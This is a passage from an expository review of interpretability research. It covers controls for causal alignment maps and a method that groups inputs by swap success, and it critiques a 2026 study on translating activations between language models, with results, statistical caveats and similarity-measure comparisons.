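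An alignment is best compared with others that had the same chance to succeed. A researcher could train the same kind of map on the same contexts, once for an untrained network and once for an algorithm that the trained model is known not to use. If those alignments transfer just as well, the original result is weak evidence about the model. For a silent direction, the better control is to randomise only the weights of the layer under test, as Makelov and colleagues did.

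An average success rate can also hide where an alignment works. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that tries swaps between every pair of inputs and groups the inputs for which swaps succeed in both directions. Suppose swaps always work between two restaurant reviews and between two film reviews, but never between a restaurant review and a film review. With equal numbers of each, the average success rate is about 50%, which could look like a mediocre alignment of one shared variable. The method would put the restaurant reviews and film reviews in separate groups, showing that the alignment works only within each context.

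### Moving activations from one model to another

Different models don't have matching activations, so transferring an activation between them requires a map. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) trains a small neural network to translate activations from the middle layer of one language model into those of another. It then tests whether a translated activation resembles the target model's own and whether it affects what the target model writes.

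To test resemblance, the study translated the activation for a question, compared it with the target model's own activations for 20 questions, and checked whether the nearest one was for the same question. To test causal effect, it inserted the translated activation while the target model processed the prompt "Answer:", let the model generate 25 tokens, and checked which of the 20 questions the text most resembled. As a control, it inserted the activation for an unrelated question.

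| Source → target | Correct match before insertion | Correct match in the generated text | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Guessing would give 5%. All three pairs did about equally well before insertion, but only one showed a causal effect. Even with that pair, the model rarely answered the question. For example, after it received the activation for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle. The activation seems to have carried the general topic more than the question itself.

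The successful result is fragile. It consists of 7 successes in 30 trials, with three trials for each of 10 questions. The reported p-value of 0.047 treats all 30 trials as independent. If the 7 successes came from only three questions, a test that counted questions instead of trials would give p = 0.25, before any correction for the number of model pairs.

Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that similarity did not reliably predict causal transfer. The three pairs had almost the same score, so they can't show whether greater similarity helps, only that this level was not enough with this method. The choice of similarity measure also matters. For Qwen2 and a fourth model, FLAN-T5, a common index called CKA was far higher for untrained versions (0.81 to 0.82) than for trained ones (0.013 to 0.015). A measure based on nearest neighbours gave the opposite order.

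The failures with Mistral are also hard to interpret because the study did not measure a within-context ceiling by inserting Mistral's own activation for a question at the same place. If that also failed to affect the text, the problem would be the method of insertion, the choice of layer or the compressed version of the model. If it worked, the translated activations would be missing something that Mistral uses, despite resembling its own.
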